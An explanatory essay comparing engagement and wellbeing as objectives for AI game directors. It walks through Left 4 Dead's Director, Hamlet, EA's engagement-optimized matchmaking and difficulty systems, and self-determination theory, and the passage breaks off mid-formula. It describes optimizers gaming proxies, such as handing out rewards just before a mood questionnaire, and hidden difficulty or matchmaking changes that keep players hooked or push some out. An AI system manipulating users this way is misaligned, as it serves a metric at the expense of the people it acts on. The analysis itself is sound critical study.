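# Should AI game directors optimize for player wellbeing or engagement?

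## What a game director does and what it can be told to maximize

A game director is software that monitors how someone plays a video game and changes the game as they play, for example by adjusting the difficulty, opponents, rewards or story. Players rarely notice the changes, which might be a health pack placed behind a door or a wave of enemies delayed by half a minute. Some directors follow a few hand-written rules, and others learn from records of past play. In both cases, someone has to decide what the changes are for. A studio can use much the same software to make a game exciting, keep people playing, sell them things or leave them better off.

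A director's objective is the quantity that developers build or train it to maximize. The two main candidates are engagement, meaning observable continued use, and wellbeing, meaning how well the player's life is going.

### The loop

Every director repeatedly records something about the player, updates its estimate of the player's state, changes the game, and records what the player does next. *AI-Enabled Serious Games* (2026), a paper on adaptive training software, describes difficulty adjustment as a control loop that measures a performance signal, compares it with a target, and adjusts a parameter to shrink the gap.

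The player model is the director's estimate of the player. It might be a single number for skill or a prediction of whether the player will quit tonight. Yannakakis (2012), in *Game AI Revisited*, sorted the ways of modeling a player's experience by where the data come from. Developers can ask players how they feel, read bodily signals such as heart rate, or infer the player's state from the play itself. Inference from play needs no sensors and interrupts nobody, but Yannakakis warned that it usually gives a low-resolution picture. Even so, Cutting, Deterding and colleagues (2023), in *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment*, knew of no reported commercial difficulty system that used anything except behavior or outcomes.

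*Exploring Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Videogames* (Sepulveda, Besoain and Barriga, 2020) describes a simple version of the comparison step. The software divides the player's current performance by the performance expected at that point. Suppose a typical player has cleared ten rooms after twenty minutes and this one has cleared seven, a ratio of 0.7. If the developer accepts anything from 0.8 to 1.2, the game is too hard for this player, and the software weakens some upcoming enemies, ideally during a loading screen or after a death, when the player won't notice. After the next few rooms, the software can check whether the ratio has moved.

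Somebody had to choose the "expected" figure, though. Sepulveda and colleagues suggest taking it from test players who reported having fun, which makes fun part of the target. A studio could instead take it from the players who stayed longest, without changing any other code.

### Left 4 Dead's AI Director

The most famous game director is the one in *Left 4 Dead*, a cooperative horror game that Valve released in 2008. Four players, the Survivors, fight through crowds of zombies, the Infected. *The AI Systems of Left 4 Dead*, by Valve's Michael Booth (2009), explains how the game's "AI Director" works.

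The software keeps one number per Survivor, an estimate of "emotional intensity." The number rises when the Infected injure the player, in proportion to the damage. It rises when the player becomes incapacitated or goes over a ledge, and when an Infected dies nearby, by more the closer the death. Otherwise it decays toward zero, except while Infected are actively attacking. The Director takes the highest of the four numbers and uses it to move through a cycle:

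- **Build-up.** The game supplies its full range of threats, including mobs of 20 to 30 zombies, until intensity crosses a threshold.
- **Peak.** The threats continue for another 3 to 5 seconds.
- **Fade.** The Director cuts new threats to a minimum and waits for intensity to fall out of the peak range. This lets the current fight play out without using up the rest period.
- **Rest.** The quiet lasts another 30 to 45 seconds, or until the team has moved far enough toward the next safe room. Then the build-up starts again.

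The Director uses the highest number among the four players, so when one player takes heavy damage, all four get a rest. Boss encounters happen regardless of the cycle, because removing them would disturb the overall pacing too much.

Booth said the purpose was to maximize "drama," by which he meant excitement and intensity. His model was Valve's earlier shooter *Counter-Strike*, where quiet tension gives way to sudden combat. He observed that constant fighting tires people and long inactivity bores them. The pacing algorithm he described does not target playtime or health, and it does not record how long anyone has played, whether they will come back tomorrow, or how they feel when they stop. It does not target difficulty either, although later accounts, including *AI-Enabled Serious Games*, often say it does. Booth was explicit that the algorithm changes the frequency of the peaks but not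 their height.

Booth listed replayability as a separate goal for Valve and tied it to long-term engagement, a growing community and continuing sales. A companion talk, *Replayable Cooperative Game Design* (Booth, 2009), put it next to the phrase "Entertainment as a Service." Another part of the Director served this goal by randomizing where enemies and weapons appeared, so that players could not memorize a map. The designers had judged that people would enjoy replaying a game with this variety. In Booth's account, the software did not measure who returned and adjust itself to raise that number. A company's reason for building a director can be quite different from the quantity the director optimizes, and arguments about "engagement" in games often confuse the two.

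### Hamlet and the idea of flow

Most directors since have adjusted difficulty. Dynamic difficulty adjustment (DDA) automatically changes a game's difficulty in response to the player's performance or predicted behavior. *AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games* (Hunicke and Chapman, 2004) describes an early and unusually clear design called Hamlet, a system built on the engine of the shooter *Half-Life*.

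Hamlet treats a player's health and ammunition much as a warehouse manager treats stock. Supplies come in, fighting uses them up, and the thing to avoid is a shortfall. Hunicke and Chapman wanted to detect "flailing," when a player repeatedly edges toward a state in which her supplies can't meet the demands of the fight. They modeled the damage in each moment as a random quantity with mean μ and standard deviation σ, independent of the moment before. After t moments the total damage is then roughly normally distributed, with mean tμ and standard deviation σ√t. If the player has health z, the chance of a shortfall is the chance that total damage exceeds z:

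P(shortfall) = 1 − F(z)

where F(z) is the probability of taking z damage or less.

In an invented example, a player has 45 health points and loses an average of 2 per second, with a standard deviation of 3. Over 20 seconds, her expected loss is 40 points, with a standard deviation of about 13, so her chance of running out is about 35%. Over 30 seconds, it is about 82%. If the fight is likely to last that long, Hamlet can place a health pack in the scene, strengthen her ammunition or make the enemies less accurate. It can also weaken enemies who have not yet appeared, which is easier to hide but has a less predictable effect. Hunicke and Chapman planned to give every intervention a penalty based on how often the player had died and how often the system had already helped, because constant help makes a game trivial. Much of this was still only planned, and they reported no test results.

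They also sketched two policies for the finished system. "Comfort Zone" would keep the player at around 50% health, with occasional swings to 25% or 75%. "Discomfort Zone" would keep experienced players at 15% or 20% most of the time. Both policies use the same predictor and controls. There is no mathematical reason to prefer either one, so choosing between them requires a view about what the player should get out of the game.

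Hunicke and Chapman based their view on flow, a concept from the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi. The University of Lille's *What is Flow?* gives the European Flow Research Network's definition of flow as a gratifying state of deep involvement that people report when they face a challenge and feel able to cope with it. Game designers draw it as a channel on a graph of challenge against skill. Players become anxious above the channel, where the game is too hard, and bored below it, where the game is too easy. Challenge therefore has to grow with skill, and DDA is an attempt to automate that adjustment.

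Flow theory is less precise than the graph suggests. Cutting and colleagues point out that flow researchers speak of a "50/50" balance without settling whether this means winning half the time or believing that the odds are even, which can be very different. *Atari Games Challenge* (2026) separates objective difficulty, the probability of failing a task, from subjective difficulty, which researchers can learn only by asking the player. Most DDA systems measure only performance, so a director that holds a player at even odds has not necessarily put them in flow. When Cutting and colleagues varied the balance for 311 players, they found no significant effect on enjoyment or engagement.

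### Fun, engagement and wellbeing

Flow appeals to game developers partly because it seems to deliver everything at once. People in flow enjoy themselves, persist, and may grow as a result. In their abstract, Sepulveda and colleagues move within a few sentences from fun to engagement to retention and monetization, as if each led to the next. Sometimes it does, but these are different goals, and someone has to specify which one the director should maximize.

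Fun is the pleasure a player feels while playing. Engagement is measured by behavior, such as playtime, sessions, return visits and, at some companies, spending. Its opposite is churn, when a player stops playing, which companies usually define as not playing for a set number of days. A director can target churn directly. Engagement-optimized matchmaking, for example, pairs opponents to keep predicted churn low rather than to make matches even. Wellbeing covers the player's whole life, including the game. Researchers usually measure it through reported mood, life satisfaction or mental health, and some look at need satisfaction, which is how much playing gives people a sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others.

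One change can serve all three objectives, so a director with any of them could make it. For example, two sisters in different cities play a cooperative game on Thursday nights, and for two weeks they have failed to get across the same bridge. The director removes a few enemies. The sisters get across, are delighted, and arrange to play again the next week, which is also when they catch up on each other's news.

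A game might reward players for logging in every day, with a streak that resets after one missed day. On day forty, a player remembers the streak at ten to midnight, gets out of bed, collects the prize and closes the game. Engagement has gone up by one session, but the player had no fun and lost some sleep. *Daily Quests or Daily Pests?* (2022) surveyed 178 people about such rewards. Some found them motivating, while others described a fear of missing out, or an obligation or chore. A happy login and a grudging one can leave identical entries in the log, so a director may not be able to tell them apart.

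Choosing fun as the objective would not solve the problem. In *Controlled by the game*, an interview study of patients with gaming disorder (the World Health Organization's diagnosis for impaired control over gaming that continues despite serious harm), participants said the fun of gaming drew them in and made it harder to end a session. For them, fun and engagement rose together while their lives got worse. A director also can't protect wellbeing simply by reducing playtime. In *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being*, a study of casual adult Nintendo players, the value players saw in games predicted their wellbeing, but the hours they played did not.

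### Why an optimizer follows the proxy

A game's log contains clicks, deaths, purchases and timestamps, but not fun or wellbeing. Developers who care about those have to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for them. Return visits are the obvious proxy, but *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that retention, while observable, doesn't directly measure enjoyment.

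Better sensors help only to a limited extent. *Biofeedback in Gameplay* (Ambinder, 2011) describes an experiment at Valve that replaced the AI Director's estimate of intensity with the player's measured skin conductance. Players reportedly enjoyed the game more, but the slides give no sample size, so the result is hard to weigh. Skin conductance also tracks arousal, the strength of a feeling, much better than whether the feeling is pleasant, so a furious player and a jubilant one can produce similar readings.

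A proxy can describe players well enough and still fail as an objective. An optimizing director estimates how each possible change would affect the measured quantity, then selects the change with the highest estimated result. The developers' purpose isn't part of that calculation. Suppose a studio wants people to enjoy its game and trains the director to maximize the share of players who return the next day, currently 40%. Repairing an unfair ambush would raise that share to 42%, while adding a streak that expires at midnight would raise it to 45%. The director selects the streak, as it was designed to do.

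Return visits may well have been a decent sign of enjoyment before anyone optimized for them, since most players who came back did so because they had liked the game. But players also come back for other reasons, and the more changes the director can try, the more likely it is to find one that raises return visits without increasing enjoyment. Optimizing for return visits therefore weakens the correlation that justified using them as a proxy.

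A developer can also use a model's predictions of the player's emotions as a proxy, but Luo and colleagues note that a director trained this way can exploit the model's errors. If the model wrongly predicts that loud explosions excite the player, the director will produce a lot of them.

How strongly the software optimizes the number also matters. Booth admitted that his intensity estimate was crude, but it worked because the Director used it only to stop sending zombies once the estimate passed a certain level. Maximizing the same estimate would favor sending zombies nonstop to be killed at close range, since nearby deaths raise it. Valve encountered a mild form of this problem in a modified version of the team shooter *Alien Swarm*, where players had to kill 100 enemies before a timer ran out. The timer sped up as the player's arousal rose, which raised arousal further. Ambinder reported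 that a decay factor helped control this positive feedback loop.

Newer techniques expand what a director can do but don't determine what it should maximize. Drama managers choose story events, and a large language model acting as game master can improvise a whole scene, which gives a director many more ways to change whatever metric the developers choose. Luo and colleagues similarly argue that foundation models, the large pretrained models behind current AI systems, expand the information available for adjusting difficulty but leave the choice of objective open. A director could also raise a wellbeing metric without improving wellbeing. If trained to raise scores on a mood questionnaire, it might improve players' lives, or it might learn to hand out a rare sword just before the questionnaire appears.

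## The case for optimizing engagement

Many people who build AI game directors optimize for engagement, and the case for doing so goes beyond money. A player who comes back tomorrow gives up an evening that could have gone to another game, a film or sleep. Economists infer what people want from tradeoffs like this, an approach called revealed preference. On this view, the studio doesn't need to work out what makes an evening worthwhile, because players judge that for themselves when they choose whether to play.

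A studio can also collect this evidence for every player. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017) treat engagement as an objective measure of a player's experience in *EOMM*, a paper based on data from the publisher Electronic Arts (EA). They were skeptical of an earlier proposal to ask players for feedback after each match, because nobody had shown with real data that this would collect enough answers. The people who answer may also be unrepresentative of players as a whole. Someone who quits in disgust probably won't answer a questionnaire, but the game's log will still record that they quit.

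Player logs can also show designers where they are wrong about their own games. In *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2017), all working at EA, wrote that the difficulty curves experienced designers draw up "have many problems." Players differ, and the same player may not mind a third failure but hate a thirtieth. When EA's software kept recommending an easier version of a level, the designers learned that they had made it too hard for most people. No single setting will suit everyone. Kotzer (2026), in *Modern Warfare Director Says 'Perfect' Matchmaking A Pipe Dream*, reports that Joe Cecot, multiplayer director of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 4*, doubts that any matchmaking system could satisfy all players. A defender of engagement would take that as a reason to adjust the game to each player's behavior, and would distrust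 a studio that claimed to know what was good for players.

Finally, players who stay fund the game by buying things or watching advertisements, and in a competitive game they also provide the opponents that everyone else needs. In *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing, Study Finds* (2026), a press release from the operations research association INFORMS, researcher Mingliu Chen argued that even a few percentage points of engagement have substantial long-term value on a platform with millions of users. Squeezing players can reduce that value. Blackman (2026), in *Why the Best Games Are Winning by Squeezing Less*, contends that gentler selling can raise both retention and revenue, and Columbia Business School reports that an easier game brought in more revenue in a field experiment.

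EA's two papers mostly take the value of engagement for granted and study how to increase it, as academic researchers often do. *Level Up*, for instance, models players' changing motivation to match them in ways that maximize play. Li, Qu and Xu (2026), in *Dynamic Balancing and Matchmaking in Competitive Live-Service Games*, treat sustained engagement as the basis of a game's long-run success and study how to manage it through matchmaking and changes to characters' strength. The argument from choice is therefore partly a reconstruction of what these researchers would need to believe. Their systems are worth examining closely because they show what the objective rewards.

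### Pairing players to keep them playing

Ordinary matchmaking pairs players of similar skill, on the assumption that people like a close match. Chen and colleagues doubted that this was always best for engagement. In a popular EA game, they looked at each player's last three results and counted how many players then stopped playing for at least seven days. The share was 5.1% after three straight losses and 3.7% after three straight wins. It was lowest, at 2.6% to 2.7%, after a few patterns, including two losses followed by a win. A win therefore does more to retain some players than others, and a matchmaker can use that difference to keep more people playing.

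Engagement-optimized matchmaking (EOMM) does this in four steps, here for one-against-one games:

1. Estimate the probability of a win, loss or draw from the two players' skill ratings.
2. Predict each player's churn after each possible result, using that player's own recent record.
3. Weight those predictions by the probabilities of the results, and add the two players' risks together.
4. Do this for every possible pair in the waiting pool, then choose the set of pairs with the lowest total.

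If s_i is player i's state (recent results, skill, frequency of play and so on), then c(s_i, s_j) is the probability that i churns after being matched with j. The two players can react differently to the same match, so c(s_j, s_i) is usually a different number. The matchmaker looks for the assignment M* that satisfies

M* = arg min over M of Σ [c(s_i, s_j) + c(s_j, s_i)]

where the sum runs over every pair in the assignment M, and M includes each waiting player exactly once. Chen and colleagues draw the pool as a graph. Every player is a node, a line joins every two players, and the weight of the line is the pair's summed churn risk. The task is then a standard one in computer science, minimum weight perfect matching, and known algorithms solve it without checking every possible assignment.

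In the second step, the opponent affects predicted churn only by changing the odds of each result. This is an important simplification, because it means a narrow loss to an equally skilled player counts the same as a hopeless loss to an expert.

In a small invented example of how the software uses this, strong players S1 and S2 always beat weak players W1 and W2, and players of equal strength each win half their games against each other. The risk that a player quits is 2% after a win and 3% after a loss, except that S1, who is on a losing streak, has a 10% risk after another loss.

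If S1 plays S2, S1 wins half the time. The two risks sum to 2 + 3 = 5 percentage points when S1 wins and 10 + 2 = 12 when S1 loses, for an average of 8.5. In every other possible match, the winner's risk is 2% and the loser's is 3%, for a total of 5.

| Assignment | First match | Second match | Summed churn risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| S1–S2 and W1–W2 | 8.5 | 5 | 13.5 |
| S1–W1 and S2–W2 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
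| S1–W2 and S2–W1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The software chooses one of the last two assignments, and the weak players always lose. Compared with even matches, S1's churn risk falls from 6% to 2% and S2's from 2.5% to 2%, while each weak player's rises from 2.5% to 3%. Overall churn therefore falls. The weak players go from an even chance of winning to no chance, but the calculation includes this only as a half-point increase in each one's churn risk.

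A defender could fairly reply that the arrangement may not last. Suppose the win ends S1's streak, so that S1's risk after a loss drops back to 3%. Every assignment now totals 10, and a mismatch no longer has an advantage. If losing has also raised the weak players' risk after another loss above 3%, the software will choose even matches. EOMM helps whichever players it can most easily keep from leaving, and sometimes those will be the weak ones. But weak players who don't become likelier to quit after a defeat get no such protection, so the software can keep giving them matches they will probably lose.

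### When even matches are best

In the example's second round, the pairing made no difference because every match had a winner and a loser. Draws can change this. Suppose churn depends only on the result of the next match, and write c(win), c(loss) and c(draw) for the three risks. A decisive match adds c(win) + c(loss) to the total, whoever plays it. A draw adds 2c(draw). If

c(win) + c(loss) > 2c(draw)

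then the matchmaker should produce as many draws as possible. Chen and colleagues assume that pairing equals does this, which makes skill-based matchmaking a special case of EOMM. If the inequality runs the other way, skill-based matchmaking becomes the worst possible policy. And if churn depends only on the player's state before the match, nobody's opponent matters and random pairing does as well as anything else.

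This result doesn't describe the game studied very well. About 20% of matches ended in a draw regardless of the skill gap, so pairing equally skilled players would not have produced noticeably more draws. Any gain had to come from differences between individual players.

To measure the gain, Chen and colleagues used 36.9 million matches played by 1.68 million people in the first half of 2016. They fitted a skill model and a churn model to these data, then simulated 10,000 rounds of matchmaking for pools of 100 to 500 players. They counted players as churned if they didn't play another such match within eight hours. For pools of 200 or more, EOMM retained on average about 0.7% more players per round than skill-based matchmaking. With 100 players it retained slightly fewer, which the researchers attributed to chance and the smaller choice of opponents.

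The simulated differences in retention were small. In a pool of 500 players, EOMM retained about 261 per round, skill-based matchmaking about 259, and a matchmaker designed to maximize predicted churn 258. The best and worst methods therefore differed by about three players. The simulation used the same churn model to choose the pairs and to decide who left, so it couldn't expose errors in that model.

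Chen and colleagues suggested that a 0.7% gain per round would compound to about 15% more players retained after 20 rounds (1.007^20 ≈ 1.15). But they drew a new pool of players for each simulated round and never followed anyone through 20 matches. The gains may not compound this way, because the software could favor a player in one round and disadvantage the same player in the next.

### Losing streaks over time

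A later model, from *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games* (Mingliu Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei, 2022; not the Chen of the EA paper), does follow players over time. It treats matchmaking as a long sequence of decisions in which each match changes who is at risk of quitting in the next. In its simplest version, there are two skill levels, strong players always beat weak ones, and people quit only after two losses in a row.

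Their *Online Appendix* calculates how long players last under skill-based matchmaking, where everyone wins half the time. A player who won their last match can expect to stay for five more rounds, and a player who lost it for three. An example with these figures shows why a mismatch helps. Suppose a strong player has just lost and a weak player has just won. If both keep meeting equals, they can expect 3 + 5 = 8 more rounds between them. If they instead play each other once before returning to even matches, the strong player wins, the weak player doesn't quit over one loss, and both stay for the next round. From there the strong player can expect five more rounds and the weak player three, so the total is 2 + 5 + 3 = 10.

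The best policy in this model pairs strong players who are one loss from quitting with weak players who are in no immediate danger of quitting, as often as it can. In some scenarios with too many weak players, it also matches weak players who are one loss from quitting against strong opponents, so they lose and leave. A policy that maximizes total engagement can therefore drive particular people out of the game. This is a problem for anyone who defends engagement as respect for each player's choice, because maximizing the total respects at most the choices of the group.

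The final version of *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, published in *Management Science*, extends the analysis to paid advantages and bots (computer-controlled opponents), two practices that players tend to dislike. When most players are weak, letting people pay for an advantage can raise overall engagement because it changes the mix of skill among players. Better matchmaking reduces the number of bots a game needs to keep people winning often enough.

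The researchers then fitted a more realistic model to data from the online chess site Lichess, which INFORMS says covered 5.4 million matches. The optimized policy increased engagement by 4% to 6% over skill-based matchmaking, or cut the percentage of bots by 3%. INFORMS also mentions gains of up to 50%, but only under certain theoretical conditions. The 4% to 6% figure is more informative, although it also comes from a model of how chess players would respond, not from a live trial.

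On Lichess, random pairing produced 2% to 6% less engagement than skill-based matchmaking in several of the models that Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei fitted, whereas the two were nearly tied in the EA simulation. They also proved that total engagement is finite under any policy, because every player eventually leaves. This rules out an advantage that keeps growing exponentially, an idea they trace to the EOMM paper.

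### Choosing difficulty for the whole game

EA's difficulty system applies the same objective to people playing alone. Earlier designs, such as Hamlet, stepped in when a player seemed to be struggling. Xue and colleagues objected that this fixes the immediate problem without accounting for how strong the help should be or how it affects the rest of the game. They wanted to choose each difficulty setting for its effect on how much the person would play in total.

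They describe a player's position by two numbers, the level k and the attempt t. Someone on their third try at level 12 is in state (12, 3). From there, one of three things happens. The player wins and moves to (13, 1), loses and moves to (12, 4), or churns, which the researchers measured as seven days without playing. Let w be the probability of winning, c_W the probability of churning after a win and c_L the probability of churning after a loss. All three can differ from state to state. The expected number of rounds still to come is then

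R(k, t) = 1 + w(1 − c_W) R(k+1, 1) + (1 − w)(1 − c_L) R(k, t+1)

The 1 counts the current round. The next term covers winning and staying, and the last covers losing and staying. The director controls w, within the limits of the game's content.

Dynamic programming can maximize this by working backwards, because the value of each state depends on the states after it. The software gives the end of the game a value of zero, since no rounds remain, then computes the values of earlier states step by step until it reaches the first attempt at the first level. Xue and colleagues cap attempts at 30 per level to keep the graph a manageable size.

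For any given state, the formula makes R a linear function of w, so the best value of w is at one end of the permitted range. If (1 − c_W) R(k+1, 1) is larger than (1 − c_L) R(k, t+1), the software should make the level as easy as it can, and if it is smaller, as hard as it can. If the two are equal, every permitted value of w gives the same R.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player who wins has a 2% chance of leaving and otherwise plays 40 more rounds on average. A player who loses has a 4% chance of leaving and otherwise plays 42 more, because they still have to beat the level. The expected number of future rounds is 0.98 × 40 = 39.2 after a win and 0.96 × 42 = 40.3 after a loss, so the software picks the hardest setting. After several more failures, the chance of leaving after a loss has risen to 12%. The expected number after a loss is now only 0.88 × 42 = 37.0, so the software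 switches to the easiest setting. To the player, this could feel like finally beating a hard level.

Maximizing the number of rounds played encourages this. Xue and colleagues chose rounds partly because they are easy to count and correlate closely with other engagement measures. They also wanted to stop the software from rushing people to the end by making everything easy. That makes sense if the worry is a game with no challenge left, but it also means that a failed attempt counts as much as a successful one, provided the player tries again.

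EA tested the system in a mobile match-three game, in which players swap colored items to line up three or more. The game already generated each starting board from one of 100 random seeds. On one level, players won 75% of the time with the easiest seed and 15% with the hardest, so the software could set the difficulty by choosing the seed. It picked at random from the five most suitable seeds to avoid repetition. Players couldn't see the adjustment, which Xue and colleagues considered essential because they thought visible help would spoil the sense of accomplishment.

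The live test began two weeks after the game's worldwide release. One group got random boards as before, while the software chose the boards for the other. EA put 10% of players in the second group for about a month, then 40% for about another month, then 70% in a third phase that was still running after about four months. Across the phases and the two mobile platforms, rounds played rose by 4.4% to 7.9% and total playtime by 4.4% to 9.0%. Revenue showed no statistically significant change. The researchers guessed that the system mostly kept players who were close to leaving, and that such players are less likely to spend.

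The test by Xue and colleagues is much better evidence than the EOMM simulation, because real people could respond in ways the model hadn't predicted. It shows that a director can increase play by changing only hidden difficulty. The totals don't separate the gain from more people staying from the gain from the same people playing longer, and the researchers did not report whether anyone enjoyed the game more. People who accept the argument from choice will take the extra rounds as proof that players did, but others will still need evidence.

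### What companies use and what players suspect

Xue and colleagues describe how EA used engagement-maximizing difficulty in several of its live mobile games. For matchmaking, the clearest example of live use comes from the Chinese company NetEase. In *EnMatch* (2024), Wang, Liu and colleagues extended engagement-optimized matchmaking to teams and tested it for two weeks in a basketball game and a role-playing game, where it led to more matches than systems built for fairness. Their design can still exclude matches with a very large skill gap, so a studio can pursue engagement while limiting how unfair matches can be. The EOMM paper reports only a simulation and doesn't establish that EA ever used the method on its players.

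OECD's *EA Sued Over AI-Driven Dynamic Difficulty to Boost Loot Box Sales* (2020) describes a class action accusing EA of secretly adjusting difficulty to sell loot boxes, which are purchases with random contents. According to PC Gamer's *FIFA 'dynamic difficulty' lawsuit dropped after plaintiffs talk to EA's engineers*, the plaintiffs claimed that the adjustments made people think their teams were worse than they were, so that they would buy more players. They dropped the case after EA gave them technical information and access to its engineers. EA's *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* states that the company owns a patent on the technology but has never used it in the *FIFA*, *Madden* or *NHL* games, and would not use it to help or hinder players in any online multiplayer mode. This is consistent with Xue and colleagues' system, which changed the boards of people playing alone.

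The patents add to the suspicion. *Realtime dynamic modification and optimization of gameplay parameters within a video game* (Aghdaie, Kolen and colleagues, 2022) describes an EA invention that adjusts difficulty in ways players may be unable to detect. It relies on a model that predicts how long people will play, according to Patent Arcade's copy of the abstract. Several of the inventors also worked on the 2017 papers. But companies patent many things they never ship, so a patent is weak evidence about any particular game.

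NetEase had a similar dispute over its team shooter *Marvel Rivals*. In August 2025, its lead combat designer said the game "does not use EOMM," as PCGamesN reported, and blamed some lopsided matches on teamwork and coordination. Skeptical players responded to the company's denials by posting screenshots of the EnMatch paper. *Marvel Rivals Devs Respond to Controversial Matchmaking Accusations* found no definitive proof that the game used such a system, though it noted that a system like EnMatch might differ enough from EOMM to make the denial technically true. NetEase's researchers have built and tested engagement-optimized matchmaking, but we can't infer from this that *Marvel Rivals* uses it. We can't infer it from a losing streak either, since ordinary matchmaking produces plenty of them by chance.

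### Habit, cost and the length of the window

One objection to the argument from choice is that players may also return out of habit or to avoid losing something. Some log in at midnight to save a streak, and others stay because leaving would mean losing a rank, a collection they paid for or the group they play with.

Defenders of engagement can reasonably reply that studios should measure it over a longer period. Resentment and boredom should eventually make players quit, so a studio that tracks whether players return over months has less reason to annoy them into one more session. The ties that make a game hard to leave also weaken somewhat over time, as friends drift away and rival games appear. On this view, optimizing for tomorrow's login is a mistake that studios can fix by measuring engagement better, without changing their goal.

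There is some practical experience behind this. linxiagong (2025), in *How to Properly Use AI to Optimize Game Matchmaking Systems?*, looks back on four years of matchmaking research. Certain patterns of wins and losses had seemed to improve same-day retention, but later work found that a sudden win after a losing streak often reduced it. A system that followed those data might keep losing players losing, since they stayed on to chase a win. linxiagong calls this "rage retention" and expects it to end in rage quitting. One proposed solution is to use measures that capture eventual churn. (EA's data had pointed the other way, with the lowest churn among players who won after two losses, but that was over seven days and possibly in a very different kind of game.)

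In practice, researchers have often used short windows. Chen and colleagues simulated churn over eight hours, and Wang and colleagues counted a player as retained if they started another match within 30 minutes. Xue and colleagues came closer to the reply's ideal by maximizing rounds over the whole game. linxiagong also concedes part of the case by advising developers to trust their intuition about fun over conflicting retention data, even though the data were supposed to correct that intuition.

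Measuring engagement over a longer window works best for detecting frustration that builds until the player leaves, and is much less useful for detecting an unwanted habit that lasts. A player who has logged in every night for three years, but would have been glad to stop after one, is never counted as churn, and a longer window only makes that player look more satisfied.

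## The case for optimizing wellbeing

A director that maximizes engagement has no reason to help a player who would have been glad to stop after a year. People who favor a wellbeing objective think the director should help her, because it has so much power over her. A board game is the same for everyone who plays it, but a director can watch one person for hundreds of hours, learn what keeps her playing and change the game accordingly, while she learns almost nothing about the director. We expect doctors, teachers and coaches to use what they know to help the person in front of them, and we'd think badly of a tennis coach who left a pupil's faults uncorrected to sell more lessons.

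Newer games increase this power. *AI Native Games* (2026), a survey of games built around AI models, warns that a model can learn what a player fears, avoids and buys, and that a companion character could then pressure her to return. The survey accepts that personalization can be good for players, but objects to its opacity and to the imbalance between player and system. *The AI Wave and the Reinvention of Game Discovery* (2026), a paper on software that recommends games, says that a system that must turn access into engagement to survive has an incentive to push engagement beyond the player's interest. It argues for maximizing the fit between player and game instead.

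### What players need from a game

To serve a player's wellbeing, a director needs some account of what wellbeing involves. Games researchers often take theirs from self-determination theory, the psychological theory that people thrive when their activities satisfy basic needs for autonomy (acting willingly), competence (being effective) and relatedness (connection to others).

*The Motivational Pull of Video Games* (Ryan, Rigby and Przybylski, 2006) tested the theory on players. In three laboratory experiments, students played Nintendo 64 games for 20 or 40 minutes and answered questionnaires before and after. In one, 50 students tried *Zelda: Ocarina of Time* (rated 97.8% on a review site) and *A Bug's Life* (56.6%). They felt more autonomous and more competent in *Zelda*, and the students who felt the largest differences also preferred it most strongly.

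The effects on wellbeing were mixed. Average mood didn't change in any of the experiments, and students usually finished with less energy than they started with. Self-esteem rose after *Zelda* but fell after all four games in another experiment. Students who felt competent while playing tended to finish with better wellbeing. But the researchers didn't control how competent anyone felt, so a student who was already having a good day might have reported feeling both capable and cheerful. The experiments also didn't measure effects that last longer than an afternoon.

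A fourth study is more useful for choosing an objective. Ryan and colleagues surveyed 730 members of an online community, 93% of them men, about massively multiplayer games. Players who felt more autonomy reported better moods after playing, but they didn't play more hours per week. Players with a strong drive for power, competition and mastery played more hours and reported worse moods. If these correlations are causal, a director trained to raise weekly hours would learn to appeal to players' drive for achievement and neglect their autonomy, while one trained to improve mood would do roughly the opposite.

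The two objectives still overlap a good deal. Satisfaction of each of the three needs predicted enjoyment and how many more months people planned to play. *A Motivational Model of Video Game Engagement* (Przybylski, Rigby and Ryan, 2010) traces both the appeal of games and their effects on wellbeing to need satisfaction. *Social, Spatial, and Self-Presence as Predictors of Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction* (2026), a study of social virtual reality, notes that frustrating people's needs can lead them to withdraw. A studio that wants players to stay for years therefore already has some reason to serve their needs.

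### What a wellbeing director would do differently

Self-determination theory distinguishes rewards that give people feedback from rewards that control them. A medal for crossing a bridge without falling gives the player feedback on her skill, while a streak that resets if she misses a day pressures her to keep playing. A director that supported autonomy would use medals more than streaks and follow the player's choice of goals. If she ignored the main quest to go fishing, it might add more unusual fish to the river, whereas another director would send a messenger to bring her back.

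The director would serve competence by fitting the challenge to the player's condition that day. *Signal-Driven Pervasive Game Design* (Macías-Cáceres, 2026) describes a framework that adjusts a game's settings to the player's real physical and mental state, so someone who had slept four hours might get an easier game that evening. The director would serve connection by putting the two sisters on the same team, even if its data showed that one of them would play longer with strangers.

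Directors optimizing for wellbeing and for engagement might differ most at the end of the evening. Suppose a player has said she wants to stop around eleven. At twenty to eleven, the director can offer a mission that takes fifteen minutes or one that takes fifty. A director optimizing for wellbeing would offer the short one, save her progress and leave the next mission's opening scene for tomorrow. With the same information, a director optimizing for engagement might start the long mission or end the short one on a cliffhanger.

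A director also has to consider players' lives outside the game, not only whether the game meets their needs. *I Would Not Be This Version of Myself Today* (2025), a study of meaningful gaming experiences, cites research in which stressful circumstances leave people's needs unmet and predispose them to obsessive play. Someone who feels useless at work may feel competent only in the game, and a director that maximized that feeling could make the game harder for her to leave.

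### An impulsive self and a reflective self

The argument from choice assumes that people who keep playing want to keep playing. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this assumption can mislead even a company that cares only about its users' happiness. It compares such a company to a host who refills a bowl of chips because a guest has emptied it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

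Kleinberg and colleagues' model describes feeds of posts and videos, but it also fits a game made of short matches. The player has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each match is worth v on average to the reflective self for as long as she still wants more, and the time it takes would be worth W if she spent it on something else. After each match, she still wants more with probability q. With probability p, the match hooks the impulsive self, and she starts another without considering whether to stop. They call p the content's "moreishness."

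On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) matches. Once she has had enough, impulse carries her through another p/(1 − p), each of which costs her W and gives her nothing. Her expected session length T and welfare S are therefore

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

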